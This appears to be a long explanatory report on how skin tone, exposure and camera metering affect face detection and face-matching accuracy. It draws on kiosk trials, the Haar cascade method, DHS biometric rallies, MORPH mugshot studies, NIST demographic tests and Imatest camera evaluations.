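Kiosk B looked for faces with two Haar cascades from the OpenCV library, one for the whole face and one for the eyes. Kiosk A used a detector that its maker doesn't disclose. To find out whether the detector caused the problem, Cook and colleagues ran three free detectors on kiosk A's pictures. They used OpenCV's Haar face cascade, a detector from the Dlib library that looks for a face-like pattern in the directions of edges, and a small neural network that also runs in OpenCV.

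They repeated this on enrolment photographs, which staff had taken before the test to identity-document standard. Volunteers faced the camera in front of a grey background, with a neutral expression and without glasses or head coverings. A detection counted only if the box included both eyes, the nose and the mouth.

| Failure to detect | Enrolment photographs | Kiosk A's pictures |
|---|---|---|
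| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

On kiosk A's pictures, the Haar cascade missed about as many people as kiosk B had failed to acquire, but skin lightness had an even larger effect. The predicted failure rate ran from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest, again for people without glasses or head coverings. The standard error of 8 points puts the rate for the darkest skin between about 12% and 43%. For Dlib, the predicted failure rate ran from 0.32% for the lightest skin to 5.91% for the darkest. Height had a larger effect on Dlib, with a predicted failure rate of 0.02% for the shortest volunteer and 22.80% for the tallest.

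This makes the Haar cascade the most likely reason for kiosk B's failures, though the two kiosks also had different cameras. Age raised the failure rate at kiosk B but not when the Haar cascade was run on kiosk A's pictures, so something else at kiosk B may have contributed.

The neural network found a face in all 622 of kiosk A's pictures. The pictures held enough information to find everyone, including the people the Haar cascade missed, so a brighter lamp wasn't the only possible fix. But the darkest tenth included only about 62 people, so the network's true failure rate for them could still be almost 5%. The study counted only missed faces, so it doesn't show whether the network reports more faces where there are none.

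Comparing the table's two columns is the closest the study comes to testing capture conditions. The same detector processed images of the same people, and the large gap at the kiosk was absent from the enrolment photographs. The Haar cascade missed only two people in those photographs. Even if both were in the darkest tenth, the failure rate for that group would be about 3%.

Taking off glasses and hats probably explains only part of this improvement. By a rough calculation from the model's coefficients, the Haar cascade would still have missed about 3% of the volunteers at kiosk A, or 15 to 20 people, if nobody had worn either. It missed only two in the enrolment photographs, so pose, background, framing or lighting must account for the rest. Cook and colleagues didn't vary the light on its own or report how bright it was in either setting, so their results can't separate the effect of lighting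 from the others.

### How a Haar cascade finds a face, and why it misses some

Paul Viola and Michael Jones introduced the method in 2001. As Viola and Jones (2004) explain in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, the detector scans a greyscale picture with a square window at many sizes. Within each window, it adds the pixel values in neighbouring rectangles and subtracts one sum from another. In OpenCV's tutorial *Cascade Classifier*, Huamán gives two examples that work well for faces: the eyes are often darker than the nose and cheeks, and darker than the bridge of the nose.

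A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 such comparisons. During training, the software picks out those that best separate faces from other things and sets a threshold for each. Viola and Jones's detector used about 6,000 of them in 38 stages, with one comparison in the first stage and ten in the second. The detector discards a window as soon as it fails one stage. This is fast because most windows show a wall or a shirt and fail early, but a face that fails an early stage is not checked by the later ones.

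With a fixed threshold, a darker face would fail first as the light dimmed, as in the HP webcam example. The Haar cascade partly corrects for this by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the pixel values in the window, so a face that is uniformly fainter gives the same result.

The correction works less well when noise adds to the standard deviation. Suppose the eyes and cheeks of a lighter face differ by 40 units, and the pixel values in the window have a standard deviation of 20. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 2. A darker face with a tenth of the signal has a difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, which also gives 2. If both pictures then gain random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the differences stay at about 40 and 4, because the noise largely cancels out when the detector adds up many pixels. But the standard deviations rise to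 √(20² + 3²) = 20.2 and √(2² + 3²) = 3.6, so the results fall to 1.98 and 1.1. A threshold of 1.5 would accept the lighter face and reject the darker one.

Like noise, a bright wall at the edge of the window raises the standard deviation. The increase is larger around a darker face, which contrasts more with the wall, so a dark face could fail even in a well-lit room. Glare on glasses may have a similar effect.

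Small losses also add up over many stages. If 38 stages each independently kept 99.9% of faces, 96% would get through all of them, but only 68% would if each stage kept 99%.

Cook and colleagues didn't test which of these mechanisms caused the failures. They suggest skin lightness matters because of how it interacts with the camera's optics. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* instead points to training on mostly lighter-skinned people. That could matter too, since the thresholds come from the training photographs, but the kiosk study didn't examine those photographs.

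### Skin lightness or race?

All three models (kiosk B, the Haar cascade and Dlib) kept skin lightness and dropped self-reported race, so lightness was the better predictor. Race may still have had an effect of its own. Its three categories needed two coefficients, so it had to improve the fit by about 13 units to stay in the model, more than twice what an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would require. With 44 failures, the model could easily drop a moderate effect.

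The laboratory had found the same pattern before, mostly in face matching. Since 2018 it has invited companies to "rallies", where volunteers test the companies' systems by walking through a mock checkpoint. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analysed eleven systems from the first rally. According to a later summary by Sirotin and Vemury (2021), all eleven used the same matching software, and its similarity scores for two pictures of the same person were higher for lighter faces. The size of this effect depended on which system took the picture, and lightness predicted the scores better than race did.

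Sirotin and Vemury then fitted a separate model to each of 148 combinations of camera and matching software from the 2019 and 2020 rallies. Face lightness remained in 61% of the models and race in 6%, and every model that included race also included lightness. The laboratory's 2023 report extended the analysis to 158 combinations and 949 people. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* reports that 57% of the combinations produced lower scores for darker skin, while an earlier presentation by Vemury and Sirotin (2022), *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, reported skin-tone effects in 85 of the 158, or 54%.

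Vemury and Sirotin also found that scores varied with skin tone among Black volunteers but not among white volunteers. If skin lightness predicted scores only because it stood in for race, it shouldn't have predicted them within one group. The result also fits the idea that systems perform worse only when reflected light falls below a certain level.

Skin lightness predicts performance better than race does, but this doesn't show whether the camera or the training is at fault, because a detector trained on few dark faces would also fail more often as skin gets darker. The eleven-system study is more helpful because it used one matching program throughout, so the differences between systems must have come from how they took the pictures.

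Results from the later rallies also suggested that the camera contributed to the gap between skin tones. In 2021, the median system identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of people with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. The best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, so a large gap was avoidable.

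The 2022 rally tested how well systems could identify people walking through in groups. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that 575 volunteers tested 40 combinations of camera and matching software. About 26 combinations identified at least 95% of people with medium skin, but only nine did so for all skin tones. Some cameras underexposed darker skin and, less often, overexposed very light skin. In Nextgov's *DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration* (2023), Sirotin attributed the exposure problems to skin reflectance, saying "fundamentally this is a physics problem".

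Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* adds that the laboratory attributed 97% of the errors to the camera, and that Vemury considered lighting a bigger problem than resolution. Across all combinations, the systems identified 91.4% of people with darker skin in groups of two and 88.8% in groups of four.

The 40 combinations involved only four capture systems, each paired with ten matching programs. Six capture systems had entered, but two dropped out. Sirotin noted that one of the ten matching programs did poorly. The nine combinations that worked for all skin tones could therefore be one capture system paired with the nine better programs, which would mean that the other three capture systems fell short for at least some skin tones.

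### Replacing the detector

Different software may be the simplest remedy for kiosks like B. Cook and colleagues recommend that libraries deprecate older detectors (mark them as outdated and discourage their use) when something better is about as easy to install. They acknowledge that neural networks need more training data and can need more computing power. But the network they tested dates from 2018 or earlier, so the better option had been available for years.

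John Howard, one of the researchers, wrote on LinkedIn, "Please don't use OpenCV in publicly facing applications that deal with faces". That advice is too broad, because the study's evidence is against the Haar cascade, and the neural network that found everyone also runs in OpenCV.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had a similar problem with a prototype for PreCheck, its programme for faster airport screening. A DHS report of January 2025 found that the prototype captured faces 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for people with darker skin, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that face matching worked well, but the software sometimes failed to detect a face in the photograph. The TSA added a manual way to take the picture while it evaluated new algorithms. The prototype sounds much like kiosk B, but the connection is unconfirmed because the study did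 not identify its kiosks.

OpenCV has since moved the Haar cascade from its main library to a separate collection of extra modules, which makes it harder to choose by accident. In a presentation on the plan for version 5, Mallick (2025) told developers to use detectors based on deep learning instead. Developers can still install the cascade, and OpenCV's documentation still includes instructions for using it. Products built on earlier versions will keep the old detector until their makers replace it.

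## Face matching when one or both photographs are too dark

Once a kiosk has a usable picture, matching software compares it with another one, so the lighting in both affects the result. In a large collection of police photographs, two dark pictures of different people were more likely to produce a false match than two of medium brightness. A dark and a bright picture of the same person tended to get a lower similarity score. But exposure explains little of the difference in false matches between African American and Caucasian women in that collection. The collection also has too few dark photographs of Caucasians to show whether darkness affects the groups differently.

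### From two photographs to one score

The matcher used in *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) shrinks each face to 112 by 112 pixels, and a neural network turns it into a list of 512 numbers. The similarity score for two faces is the cosine of the angle between their lists. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

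At a threshold of 0.4, two photographs of the same person that score 0.35 count as a false non-match, and photographs of two different people that score 0.45 count as a false match. Anything that raises all scores produces more false matches and fewer false non-matches.

Darkness can raise or lower match scores. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) show pictures of two different people that scored 0.005 when both were well exposed and 0.339 when both were under-exposed. The paper attributes the increase to dark faces containing less of the detail that distinguishes one person from another.

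False match rates are usually small fractions of a percent, but a police database search can still produce many false matches because it makes so many comparisons. At a rate of 0.33%, comparing one photograph with those of 10,000 other people would produce about 33 false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to misidentification by face recognition as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Police identified Christopher Gatlin, whose wrongful arrest the report describes, from a grainy photograph.

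### The MORPH photographs

Wu and colleagues used 127,319 photographs from MORPH, a collection of mugshots labelled by race and gender. The subjects faced the camera in front of a grey background, under consistent indoor lighting. The researchers measured face brightness as the average grey value of the skin, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). They left out the eyes, eyebrows and nose, and everything below the nose, where a beard could affect the result.

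They then sorted all the photographs by brightness and called the darkest 15% under-exposed and the brightest 15% over-exposed. The published counts of image pairs can be used to calculate how many photographs of each group fell into these categories. The last column gives the share in the range that Wu and colleagues found best for matching.

| Group | Average face brightness | Among the darkest 15% | Among the brightest 15% | Between 160 and 205 |
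|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian women | 191 | 0.6% | 39% | 59% |
| Caucasian men | 188 | 0.8% | 33% | 62% |
| African American women | 144 | 19% | 5% | 28% |
| African American men | 139 | 25% | 4% | 24% |

If a photo studio uses the same lighting for everyone, its darkest pictures will mostly show the people with the darkest skin. That makes exposure and skin tone hard to separate. If a face matcher does badly on these pictures, the cause could be too little light or the images it was trained on.

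The "under-exposed" photographs are studio portraits that are dark only relative to others in the same collection, and they probably have much less noise than a picture taken in a dim room.

### False matches by brightness

Wu and colleagues compared photographs of different people within each group, using one threshold for everyone. They set the threshold so that about 1 in 10,000 comparisons between Caucasian men gave a false match. The table shows the false match rates for ArcFace, a widely used open matcher, and leaves out categories with fewer than a million pairs.

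| Brightness of the two photographs | Caucasian women | Caucasian men | African American women | African American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the darkest 5% | – | – | 0.519% | 0.046% |
| Both in the next darkest 10% | – | – | 0.487% | 0.044% |
| Both in the middle 70% | 0.036% | 0.010% | 0.327% | 0.037% |
| Both in the next brightest 10% | 0.055% | 0.012% | – | 0.092% |
| Both in the brightest 5% | 0.101% | 0.026% | – | – |
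| One from the darker 10%, one from the brighter 10% | – | 0.005% | 0.136% | 0.017% |

Pairs of very dark photographs had 1.6 times the false match rate of medium-brightness pairs for African American women, and 1.2 times for African American men. Very bright pairs raised the rate more, by a factor of 2.8 for Caucasian women and 2.7 for Caucasian men. Wu and colleagues also tested a commercial matcher, and its false match rate was higher for both dark and bright pairs, though the increases were mostly smaller.

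Given the dashes in the first two rows, we cannot tell from MORPH whether dark photographs would increase false matches more for African American women than for Caucasian women. The 1,222 pairs of under-exposed Caucasian women in the second row come from only about 50 photographs and produced a single false match.

Fixed lighting could still widen the gap between groups by under-exposing only one of them. The error rate is 0.487% for pairs of African American women when both pictures are under-exposed, and 0.036% for pairs of Caucasian women when both pictures have middling exposure, a gap of 0.45 percentage points. When all the pictures have middling exposure, the gap is 0.29 points.

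To explain the effect of brightness, Wu and colleagues propose a "brightness information metric", which is the average distance of the skin pixels' values from their mean. If half the pixels have a value of 100 and half 140, the mean is 120 and the metric is 20. For African American women, the metric averaged 34.5 in pictures of medium brightness, 29.6 in under-exposed ones and 24.5 in the darkest. For Caucasian women, it fell from 36.0 in pictures of medium brightness to 26.4 in the brightest.

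This supports the idea that badly exposed faces have less usable detail, but the metric is a rough measure of that detail. Halving every pixel value would cut the metric from 20 to 10, though software could reverse most of the change. A hard shadow across half the face would raise the metric without adding any detail about the person. The metric also predicts errors poorly in some cases. For African American men, it was much lower in the darkest pictures (24.5) than in moderately over-exposed ones (33.7), but the false match rate was twice as high for the over-exposed pairs.

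### Same-person pairs and d'

A matcher works well if same-person scores are far above different-person scores. Wu and colleagues measure the separation with d' (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages relative to the typical spread of the scores:

d' = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. If same-person pairs average 0.76, different-person pairs average 0.04, and both have a standard deviation of 0.09, then d' is 0.72 / 0.09, or 8.

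For African American women, d' fell from 8.2 when both photographs had medium brightness to 7.9 when both were under-exposed and 7.5 when both were among the darkest. For African American men, d' fell from 9.9 to 9.6 and 8.9 under the same conditions. Over-exposure reduced d' from 8.3 to 7.9 for Caucasian women and from 8.9 to 8.7 for Caucasian men.

When one picture was dark and the other bright, pairs of different people got lower similarity scores, which reduced false matches. But scores for two pictures of the same person fell even further, so at a fixed threshold more people would fail to match their own photograph. This would be a problem for a traveller with a well-lit passport photograph and a dark picture from the gate. Wu and colleagues show the drop in scores in graphs but don't give false non-match rates.

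### How much of the gap exposure explains

Even when both photographs were of medium brightness, African American women had nine times the false match rate of Caucasian women. The effect of a dark pair is small by comparison. Combining the published categories gives African American women an overall rate of 0.327%, the same as for their medium-brightness pairs alone. Only about 4% of their pairs consist of two dark photographs, and these are offset by pairs with very unequal brightness, which have lower rates.

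For Caucasian women, the overall rate is 0.041%, slightly above the 0.036% for middling pairs. If the studio had discarded every photograph outside the middle 70%, the ratio between the two groups would therefore have risen from about 8 to 9. Better-matched exposure might still help, because the middle category is broad and African American women's pictures are probably concentrated in its darker part. But removing a ninefold gap would take a much larger effect than the measured differences suggest.

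The values of d' suggest another explanation. For two photographs of middling brightness, d' was 8.2 for African American women and 8.3 for Caucasian women, so ArcFace separated same-person from different-person pairs almost equally well in both groups. False match rates can still differ greatly if all the scores are higher in one group, because the same threshold applies to everyone. In Pangelinan and colleagues' test, same-person scores were higher for African American women.

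The commercial matcher had the opposite gap on the same photographs. With middling photographs, its false match rate was 0.026% for African American women and 0.053% for Caucasian women. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this, partly because the company's training data is secret. The direction of the gap depended on the matcher, so the gap can't be due to the photographs alone.

### Exposure or skin tone?

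Earlier studies looked at skin tone instead of brightness, and their results were mixed. According to Wu and colleagues, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) had several people rate skin tone in MORPH photographs and found no clear evidence that darker skin led to more false matches. Boyu Lu and colleagues (2019) used celebrity photographs from the web, in which online workers had rated skin tone from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Matching got worse from tone 1 to tone 5 but was better for tone 6 than for tone 5.

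The second study did find a relationship between skin tone and accuracy, but accuracy did not fall with each darker tone. The web photographs came from many cameras and places, so the light may have varied with skin tone in ways nobody recorded. Wu and colleagues object that raters may have recognised a celebrity and let the person's race influence the skin tone they chose.

Krishnapriya and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the brightness results, because both come from MORPH photographs. But the increase in false matches when both photographs were dark was modest, and uncertain skin-tone ratings could hide it. The raters may also have allowed for the lighting when they judged skin tone. A badly lit person with medium skin would then count as medium in the skin-tone study but dark in the brightness study.

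Another problem is that a picture's brightness depends on skin tone as well as exposure. Two African American women whose pictures are in the darkest 5% probably have similar skin tones as well as similar exposure, and may resemble each other more than two women chosen at random. A dark and a bright picture often show women with different skin tones. Wu and colleagues' false match rates could therefore follow this pattern even if exposure had no effect on the matcher. Their example of the same two people photographed twice avoids the problem, but it is only one example.

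Pairs of photographs of the same person are more informative about lighting, because a large difference in brightness between them is more likely to come from the light or the camera than from a tan.

### Balancing the brightness of the two groups

Pangelinan and colleagues studied such pairs, again from MORPH. They used only photographs of women, to avoid the effects of facial hair, with about 33,000 pairs for Caucasian women and 83,000 for African American women. Scores averaged about 0.72 for Caucasian women and 0.76 for African American women.

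In this study, d' measures the distance between the two groups' same-person scores, so a smaller value is better. The averages were 0.04 apart and the typical spread was about 0.077, which gives a d' of 0.52. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random African American pair would score higher than a random Caucasian pair 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

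The researchers tried three ways of choosing more comparable photographs:

- In the first experiment, they took the median brightness of each face and the difference between the two pictures in each pair. They then matched each Caucasian pair with an African American pair that had the same difference, and kept the pairs with the smallest differences.
- The second experiment used the spread of brightness within each face. A graph of how often each pixel value occurs can have one peak or several, and single-peaked pictures were often badly exposed. The best selection left out all of these and required at least one picture in each pair to have three or more peaks.
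- In the third, they also left out single-peaked pictures, then looked for Caucasian and African American pairs whose graphs overlapped as much as possible.

The table shows the result that the paper highlights for each experiment. The last column is an estimate from d'.

| Selection | Pairs per group | Average score, Caucasian | Average score, African American | d' | African American pair scores higher |
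|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | – | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 64% |
| Smallest brightness difference within pairs | 1,000 | +4.2% | +1.4% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Several peaks in brightness | 3,000 | +4.7% | +1.3% | 0.22 | 56% |
| Most similar brightness across groups | 1,000 | +5.9% | +3.7% | 0.36 | 60% |

The gap shrank by 46.8%, 57.6% and 30.6%, and both groups' scores improved each time. Between 42% and 69% of the original gap remained.

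The first experiment didn't make the two groups equally bright. A Caucasian pair with values of 200 and 201 could be matched with an African American pair with values of 100 and 101. The third experiment came closest to balancing brightness itself, and it reduced the gap least. With 1,000 pairs per group, though, d' has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the first and third results may not really differ.

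The gap narrowed partly because the better-scoring group's scores fell. In the first experiment, the gap was 24% smaller with the 10,000 best-matched pairs. Using only the best 1,000 raised the Caucasian average from 0.747 to 0.751 but lowered the African American average from 0.776 to 0.771. This drop in African American women's scores accounted for slightly more than half of the further narrowing.

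Choosing pairs with almost identical brightness may also favor photographs taken around the same date, when the person had the same hairstyle and was nearly the same age. The second experiment's best result could include only about 11% of the Caucasian pairs, so it is weak evidence about the photographs the studio usually took.

The second experiment suggests why Caucasian women scored lower. In their single-peaked pictures, the peak was usually close to white, and in 40% of these pictures at least a quarter of the skin had a value above 240. Skin this bright has lost detail that a matcher needs. The studio lights seem to have been too strong for many women with lighter skin. In the Department of Homeland Security's airport-style tests, by contrast, most of the systems that showed a difference gave lower same-person scores to people with darker skin. Which group scores lower may depend partly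 on which skin tone the lights and camera suit.

The paper doesn't report how many errors the selections would prevent. If the threshold were 0.4, the average Caucasian pair would score about four standard deviations above it, and almost all pairs would match with or without balancing. False non-matches come from the few pairs with very low scores, and the average score is a poor guide to how many of those there are.

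### Adjusting the light to each person

For controlled photographs such as those in passports and driving licences, Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lights for each person until face brightness falls within a target range. They found that 160 to 205 worked best overall for the four groups. When both pictures had a face brightness between 160 and 200, d' was 8.4 for African American women and 8.6 for Caucasian women, compared with 8.2 and 8.3 for the whole middle category.

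Under the standard tone curve, raising a face's brightness from 140 to 180 takes about 1.7 times as much light, which a stronger lamp or a longer exposure could supply. Brightening the finished file would also reach 180, but it would not recover detail that the camera never recorded. For many Caucasian subjects, the studio would have to reduce the light, since about a third of the men's pictures and two fifths of the women's were among the brightest 15%.

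The advice to give every face the same brightness is easy to follow and would help most where two pictures of the same person now differ in brightness. It is less likely to reduce false matches, because it would also remove the pairs with very unequal brightness, which are the least likely to produce false matches.

A single brightness target for everyone could also conflict with the rules for passport photographs, which require brightness and contrast that "show skin tones naturally". Someone with very dark skin may look unnaturally light at a brightness of 160. Sirotin (2022) recommends instead that systems be able to take good pictures across the full range of measured skin tones, which doesn't require every face to have the same brightness.

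The Wu and Pangelinan teams both selected existing photographs rather than relighting anyone. The African American women whose pictures fall between 160 and 205 probably have lighter skin than those whose pictures don't. A studio could test the advice by photographing the same people under fixed and adjusted lights and running both sets through a matcher.

### NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of face matching, on algorithms that developers submit. Its results suggest that lighting affects false non-match rates more than false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* states that under-exposing photographs of people with dark skin, or over-exposing photographs of people with fair skin, raises false non-match rates. Differences in false match rates appear even in good photographs. NIST attributes them to algorithms that give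 some groups higher scores, possibly because the training images included too few people from those groups.

In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor below 3. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that NIST listed "analyze cause and effect" among the things its report did not do.

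NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives more recent examples. On well-controlled portraits, one algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. In searches of a large database, the estimated false match rate for West African women was about 4 times that for Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another. Both algorithms searched the same photographs, so lighting alone can't explain the difference between these two ratios.

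NIST measures false match rates on pairs of high-quality portraits, and false non-match rates by comparing such portraits with medium-quality airport photographs, so these tests don't show what happens when both photographs are dark. NIST acknowledges that poor photographs could widen or narrow the differences in false matches, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers don't yet fully understand how.

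False non-matches have become rare for many algorithms, which may leave less room for a gap due to lighting. In March 2026, an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 failed to match 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photographs, at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Even with an average of about 1%, the rate could be much higher for badly lit photographs of one group. Singal reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (2026) that low image quality scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency.

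Algorithms have become more tolerant of poor pictures, but differences between demographic groups remain. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms had changed in NIST's September 2026 update but the disparities had persisted.

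## How cameras expose different skin tones in low light

Wu and colleagues advise studios to adjust the lamps until each face reaches a target brightness. Many webcams and phones similarly adjust the exposure when they detect a face. When the camera-testing company Imatest compared six devices, most brightened the whole picture as the face got darker. This made dark faces visible but often overexposed everything else. The test measured picture quality, so it didn't measure how often software would have missed or mismatched the same faces. Several remedies improve pictures taken in dim light, but there is little evidence on whether they reduce errors equally for all skin tones.

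### The Imatest tests

In *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones*, Borek, Schwartz and Spooner (2024) tested three webcams and three smartphones under more than 15 lighting conditions. They filmed a colour chart beside two mannequin heads, one dark-skinned and one light-skinned, and then beside ten life-size prints of AI-generated faces, one for each tone on the Monk scale.

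The two measures for each scene were how far the face's lightness was from its target and how far the chart's 24 colours were from their true values. The colour error is in CIEDE2000 units, where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable and anything above 5 is clearly visible.

One webcam didn't adjust its exposure to faces. It reproduced the colour chart about equally well in every scene but severely underexposed the dark mannequin. A second webcam did adjust to faces and exposed the dark mannequin much better. But its colour error on the chart was 20 with the dark mannequin in the scene and only 3.5 with the light one, because the longer exposure or higher gain had washed out some of the colours.

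With the ten printed faces, four of the six devices brightened the scene progressively as the face got darker. The exceptions were the webcam without face-based exposure and a phone that Borek (2024), in *Equity in Camera Technologies*, identifies as Google's Pixel 6 Pro. The Pixel also performed best overall, ahead of two newer phones from other companies.

Errors in both face lightness and chart colours tended to be larger for darker skin tones and varied more between devices, so the choice of camera matters more for people with dark skin.

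The paper includes results for scenes at 20 lux and 250 lux, but no discussion of whether the gap between skin tones changed with light level. Comparing the two scenes wouldn't isolate the effect of brightness because the light also differed in colour, from a warm lamp at 20 lux to cool white at 250 lux.

The paper also does not report noise, which matters most in the dim scenes. Raising the gain brightens the noise along with the face, so a dark face at 20 lux could get a good exposure score and still be too grainy for a detector or matcher.

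Borek (2025), in *Improving Image Equity*, found that the printed faces were brighter and more yellow-green than real skin, so the 2024 test may have understated how much cameras brighten a scene for a real person with dark skin.

Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026) tested newer prints in *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data* by photographing ten people and then their life-size portraits in the same lighting. Most colour differences between each person and their portrait were below 5, but the match was worse in low light and for darker skin. Accidentally uneven lighting caused some of the mismatch in low light. The dimmest setting was 200 lux, so it is unclear how well such prints stand in for people at 20 lux.

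### How a camera sets its exposure

Manufacturers rarely publish their exposure methods in full, according to *Personalized Exposure Control Using Adaptive Metering and Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The basic process, called metering, starts with a preview frame. The camera averages the brightness of the whole frame, a small spot or a detected face. It then compares the average with a target and adjusts the exposure:

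new exposure = old exposure × target / measured average

A camera can increase the exposure by keeping the shutter open longer or raising the gain. It adjusts the exposure again on each new frame until the brightness is steady.

Suppose someone sits in front of a bright wall that sends 150 units of light to the camera. A lighter face sends 32 units and a darker face sends 11, in proportion to the average reflectances of 0.32 and 0.11 used earlier. The face fills a fifth of the frame, and the camera sets its exposure so that the frame averages 18% of the sensor's maximum.

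If the camera meters the whole frame, the average with the darker face is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 150, or about 122 units. Scaling that average to 18% puts the face at 18% × 11 / 122, or 1.6%. The table compares this result with that of a camera that detects the face and sets it to 18%.

| Metering | Lighter face | Wall behind it | Darker face | Wall behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 4.6% | 21% | 1.6% | 22% |
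| Face only | 18% | 84% | 18% | 245% (recorded as pure white) |

Face metering raises the exposure about fourfold for the lighter face and elevenfold for the darker one. The elevenfold increase pushes the wall beyond the sensor's range, while the fourfold increase does not, which is the trade-off Imatest found. Even if the camera aimed for only 9%, so that dark skin still looked dark, the wall would reach 123% and lose all detail.

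This correction depends on the camera finding the face first. Suppose the detector only finds faces that reach 3% of the sensor's maximum. It finds the lighter face at 4.6%, and face metering then raises that face to 18%. It misses the darker face, which stays at 1.6% because the camera keeps metering the wall. The lighter face goes from 2.8 times as bright as the darker one to 11 times as bright. Other software that uses the picture, such as an exam program, then has more trouble finding the darker face.

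A weak lamp that doubled the light on the darker face would raise it to 3.2%, enough for the detector to find the face. Face metering would then adjust the exposure to suit it.

The 3% threshold is invented, and a detector that adjusts for contrast could find much fainter faces. In the Imatest scenes, the devices that brightened the picture must have found the dark faces, but the background was plain grey. How often the detector fails first in ordinary rooms is unknown.

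### From film to Real Tone

Photographs of dark skin had exposure and colour problems before digital cameras existed. In the 1950s, Kodak introduced "Shirley cards", reference prints of a light-skinned woman that photo labs used to calibrate their printing machines. Borek, Limbocker and Monk write that darker skin often came out underexposed, with little contrast or detail and sometimes the wrong hue. The first multiracial card appeared in 1995. The ColorChecker, a colour chart that camera testers have used since 1976, has only two skin-tone patches among its 24 colours.

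Google gives a similar explanation for digital cameras. It says their sensors and software were developed largely with data that treated light skin as the baseline. Google began work on the problem in 2020 and introduced Real Tone, a set of changes to its phone cameras, with the Pixel 6 in 2021. It retrained its face detector on more diverse faces and lighting conditions. It also changed how the camera sets exposure and white balance, and reduced the effect of stray light, which can make dark skin look washed out.

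Imatest's result for the Pixel 6 Pro is the best independent evidence that these changes work, although it doesn't isolate the effect of Real Tone from that of the phone's other hardware and software. The phone's advantage may also not extend to every difficult scene. In *Cameras struggle with dark skin*, Velazco (2022) compared a Pixel 7 Pro with an iPhone 14 Pro Max and a Samsung Galaxy S22 Ultra for The Washington Post. Google had added more than 10,000 images to the data used to tune the Pixel 7's camera, partly to improve how it renders dark skin in low light.

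Velazco photographed visitors to a San Francisco square, and their preferences among the phones varied. A mother and daughter posed at night with their backs to a bright shop display. The Pixel did worst, leaving the mother's face hard to see, and the daughter thought the Samsung showed their skin tone better. This is a single scene, but metering matters most in backlit scenes like it.

Other companies have changed how they test cameras. The Valued Camera eXperience (VCX) standard for webcams uses a dark and a light mannequin. Borek, Schwartz and Spooner argue that two skin tones are too few, because the errors in their test varied so much among the darker tones.

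### Collecting more light

A longer exposure reduces noise but increases blur. Suppose a face is 15 centimetres wide, covers 150 pixels and moves at 10 centimetres per second. It moves about 3 pixels during an exposure of 1/30 of a second. The darker face in the example above needs an exposure 2.9 times as long to send the sensor as much light as the lighter one, so it moves about 10 pixels. Using longer exposures for darker faces therefore reduces the difference in noise but makes darker faces blurrier than lighter ones. In an entry for an advertising award, on Love the Work, Google claims that Real Tone made night portraits of people with darker skin less blurry, but gives no measurements.

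Merging a burst of short exposures limits blur if the software aligns the frames well. Phones can also vary the exposure between frames, using a short one for a bright window and a long one for the face in front of it.

One experimental sensor sets the exposure of each pixel separately. In *A closed-loop all-electronic pixel-wise adaptive imaging system for high dynamic range video* (2019), the sensor exposed most of the dark background for 240 milliseconds and brightly lit cut-out shapes for less time, which made details in both visible. The scene was stationary, though, and a person could easily move in 240 milliseconds.

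Adding visible light avoids this trade-off and, as in the earlier sensor example, reduces the difference between the lighter face's higher signal-to-noise ratio and the darker face's lower one. A lamp in front of the person also reduces the contrast between the person and a bright background.

The evidence on recognition errors is less direct. Pangelinan and colleagues narrowed the gap in similarity scores by selecting photographs with more comparable brightness, not by adding light. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) examined how recognition errors changed as the researchers discarded the pictures with the worst exposure scores. Under-exposure affected darker and lighter skin about equally, while over-exposure affected darker skin more.

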